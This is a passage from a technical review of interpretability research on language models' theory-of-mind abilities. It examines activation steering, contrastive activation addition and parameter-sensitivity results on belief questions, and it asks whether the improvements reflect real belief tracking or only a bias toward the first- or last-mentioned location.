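After "goes to get", adding the vector favoured the start location whether or not it was correct, and subtracting it favoured the end location in every case. The exception was adding the vector to false-belief passages that already say "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that adding more of the same signal is disruptive there because accuracy was already near its maximum.

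The vector changes the model's preference between the start and end locations, but it doesn't improve the model's use of what the protagonist saw. The two passages in each pair have the same protagonist, knowledge and order of locations, so none of these can explain the difference between them. The vector therefore can't be a last-mention rule, though it might still change how strongly order affects the answer.

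But the pairs differ in more than the verb. One passage in each pair ends "thinks the keys are in the" and the other "goes to get the keys from the". Some of the effect could come from the different prepositions, or from describing a trip to fetch something rather than where it is. A vector based on "thinks the keys are in the" and "knows the keys are in the" would isolate the verb better.

Zhu and colleagues also steered answers, using directions taken from their probes on BigToM. They selected the attention heads whose probes were most accurate and pushed the activations of each along a chosen direction:

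new activation = old activation + α · σ · θ

Here θ is the direction, σ is how much the activations normally vary along it, and α sets the strength of the push. The most effective direction came from the four-way probe and pointed towards texts in which the protagonist believes something false. These are the accuracies on questions about what the protagonist believes:

| Model | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
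| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, 7 billion, unchanged | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion, unchanged | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Random directions hardly changed these scores. The direction from the probe for the protagonist's belief alone also had little effect, leaving Mistral right on 30% of false-belief stories. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the facts may have outweighed this direction. Using the other two-way probe to steer against the facts raised Mistral's accuracy to 49% on false-belief stories and lowered it to 84% on true-belief stories.

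Steering nearly doubled the share of stories Mistral got right in both versions, but a general shift towards naming the earlier state could produce most of this improvement without better belief tracking. If every wrong answer names the other state, Mistral names the earlier state in 5% of true-belief stories and 33% of false-belief ones before steering, and in 15% and 66% after it. These increases are about 1.2 and 1.4 in log-odds, so the shift is nearly the same whether or not the protagonist saw the change. The unsteered model was already sensitive to what the protagonist saw, but a preference for the later state often outweighed that sensitivity. These estimates are approximate because some of Mistral's errors after steering were invalid answers.

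DeepSeek's average accuracy also rose, from 60% to 68.5%, but the share of stories it got right in both versions barely changed. The table implies that the share it got wrong in both versions fell from 17% to 1%, while the share it got right in exactly one rose from 46% to 61%. If its answers to the stories it got right in exactly one version were valid, the model gave the same state in both versions of each story, regardless of what the protagonist saw.

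It is unclear what the steering direction represents, because a false belief in BigToM always matches the first-mentioned state. Steering might make the model treat the protagonist as unaware of the change, or it might make the model favour the first-mentioned state. The same direction also improved accuracy on questions about what a protagonist would do, with Mistral's rising from 30% to 40% on false beliefs, but those stories mention the states in the same order. Steering the model on stories that mention the later state first would show which explanation is right.

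*Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that contrastive activation addition can also improve performance on belief questions. Like the "think" vector, this method adds the difference between a model's activations for two contrasting sets of prompts. Here too, a higher score on false-belief questions could come from a stronger preference for the original state.

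### Changing the weights that handle position

Researchers can also alter the model's parameters, and such a change affects every text the model processes. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, developed a method for finding a very small set of parameters that strongly affect performance on theory-of-mind tasks. These parameters also affected how well models locate information in a text and understand language in general, and the size of the effect depended on the model's architecture.

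Stevens News, the news service of Stevens Institute of Technology, links the result to rotary positional encoding, a common way of giving a model information about where words are. When a model compares a word at position m with one at position n, this method rotates pairs of numbers in their activations by angles proportional to m and n. For one pair of numbers, with lengths q and k, the strength of the match is

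q · k · cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

where φ is the angle between them before the rotation and θ is the rotation per position. The match therefore depends on how far apart the words are. In the release, the researcher Denghui Zhang says models use such patterns for tracking positions to form internal "beliefs".

A model that tracks beliefs also needs information about position, so this dependence on position doesn't by itself show a recency rule. To track beliefs, a model has to work out whether Tom moved the key from the drawer to the jar or the other way round, and whether Mira left before or after he moved it. Damage to the same parameters could therefore lower accuracy both in a model that repeats the last location and in one that tracks what Mira saw.

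The order gap would help show whether the parameters mainly support a last-mention rule or belief tracking. In the first case, damaging them should shrink the gap on stories with balanced orders. In the second, average accuracy should fall while the gap remains or grows.
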